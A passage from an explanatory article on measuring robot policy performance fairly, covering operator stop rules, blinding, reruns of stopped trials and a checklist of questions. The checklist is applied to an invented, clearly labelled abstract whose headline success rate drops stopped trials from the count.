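*RoboArena* (2025) instead combines many double-blind comparisons from different institutions. Each comparison evaluates two programs as a pair, without a prescribed scene or task, so the institutions don't have to recreate identical conditions. Operators at different sites may still differ in when they stop a trial.

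Blinding removes prejudice about a robot's name or maker, but the operator still sees how the robot moves. Arkhangelskiy notes that the person who annotated PhAIL's videos couldn't be considered blind, because the models had recognisable ways of moving and grasping. The operators didn't know which model was running, yet PhAIL's stop rates ranged from 2.0% to 18.6%. Randomising the order doesn't prevent one trial from affecting the next. If A breaks a glass, the operator may be more nervous during B's next trial.

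Operators are more consistent when they follow a written stop rule, such as pressing the button when the glass is within 5 cm of the table edge and moving towards it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that results based on interventions are highly sensitive to the chosen threshold, so testers should publish the rule with the results. Even under the same rule, q can differ between robots. If A always passes close to the edge under good control, while B gets there only when it has lost control, most of A's stops will be needless and most of B's will be necessary.

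The testers can address this by rerunning a random sample of each robot's stops to estimate its q. Suppose they rerun 20 of A's stops and 6 fail, as before, and rerun all 5 of B's and 2 fail. The estimated failure rates are then 23.4% for A and 22% for B. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points in A's favour to 14 in B's, so the testers can't say which robot is better. This conclusion is less satisfying than either of the highly significant results above, but easier to defend.

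Errors in the reruns may not cancel out between the robots, though. Restarting from a standstill could change A's behaviour more than B's if only A's program relies on earlier camera images.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

Readers often have much less information than this. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say that robot papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs or the criteria for success. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent papers on robot control models and found that they typically had only 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. With 10 trials, an observed success rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

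Consider this invented abstract:

> We present GlassHand, a control policy for fragile objects. In real-world tests with 100 trials per policy, GlassHand achieves a success rate of 81%, compared with 79% for the previous best policy.

Suppose that GlassHand is robot A and the previous best policy is robot B. A reader could ask:

1. **How many successes were there, and out of how many trials?** The abstract suggests 81 deliveries in 100 trials. In fact, GlassHand delivered 50 glasses, and the researchers divided by the 62 trials that nobody stopped.
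2. **How many trials did somebody stop, and how did the researchers count them?** They left out 38 stops for GlassHand and 5 for the other policy. If a paper gives an intervention rate instead, readers also need to know what counted as an intervention and whether the rate is a share of trials or of time.
3. **Does the rate describe the robot alone or the robot with its operator?** The 81% is not a reliable figure for either. With the operator present, 12% of trials ended in a broken glass. Without one, GlassHand's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 88%, even before allowing for chance.
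4. **Did both robots have the same operators and stop rule, and did the operators know which robot was running?** The abstract gives no information about this, and the large difference in stops is a good reason to ask.
5. **Did anybody find out how the stopped trials would have ended?** The abstract doesn't mention any reruns, and without them readers have only the bounds.
6. **Would another way of counting change the winner?** If stops count as failures, GlassHand's success rate is 50% and the previous best policy's is 75%.
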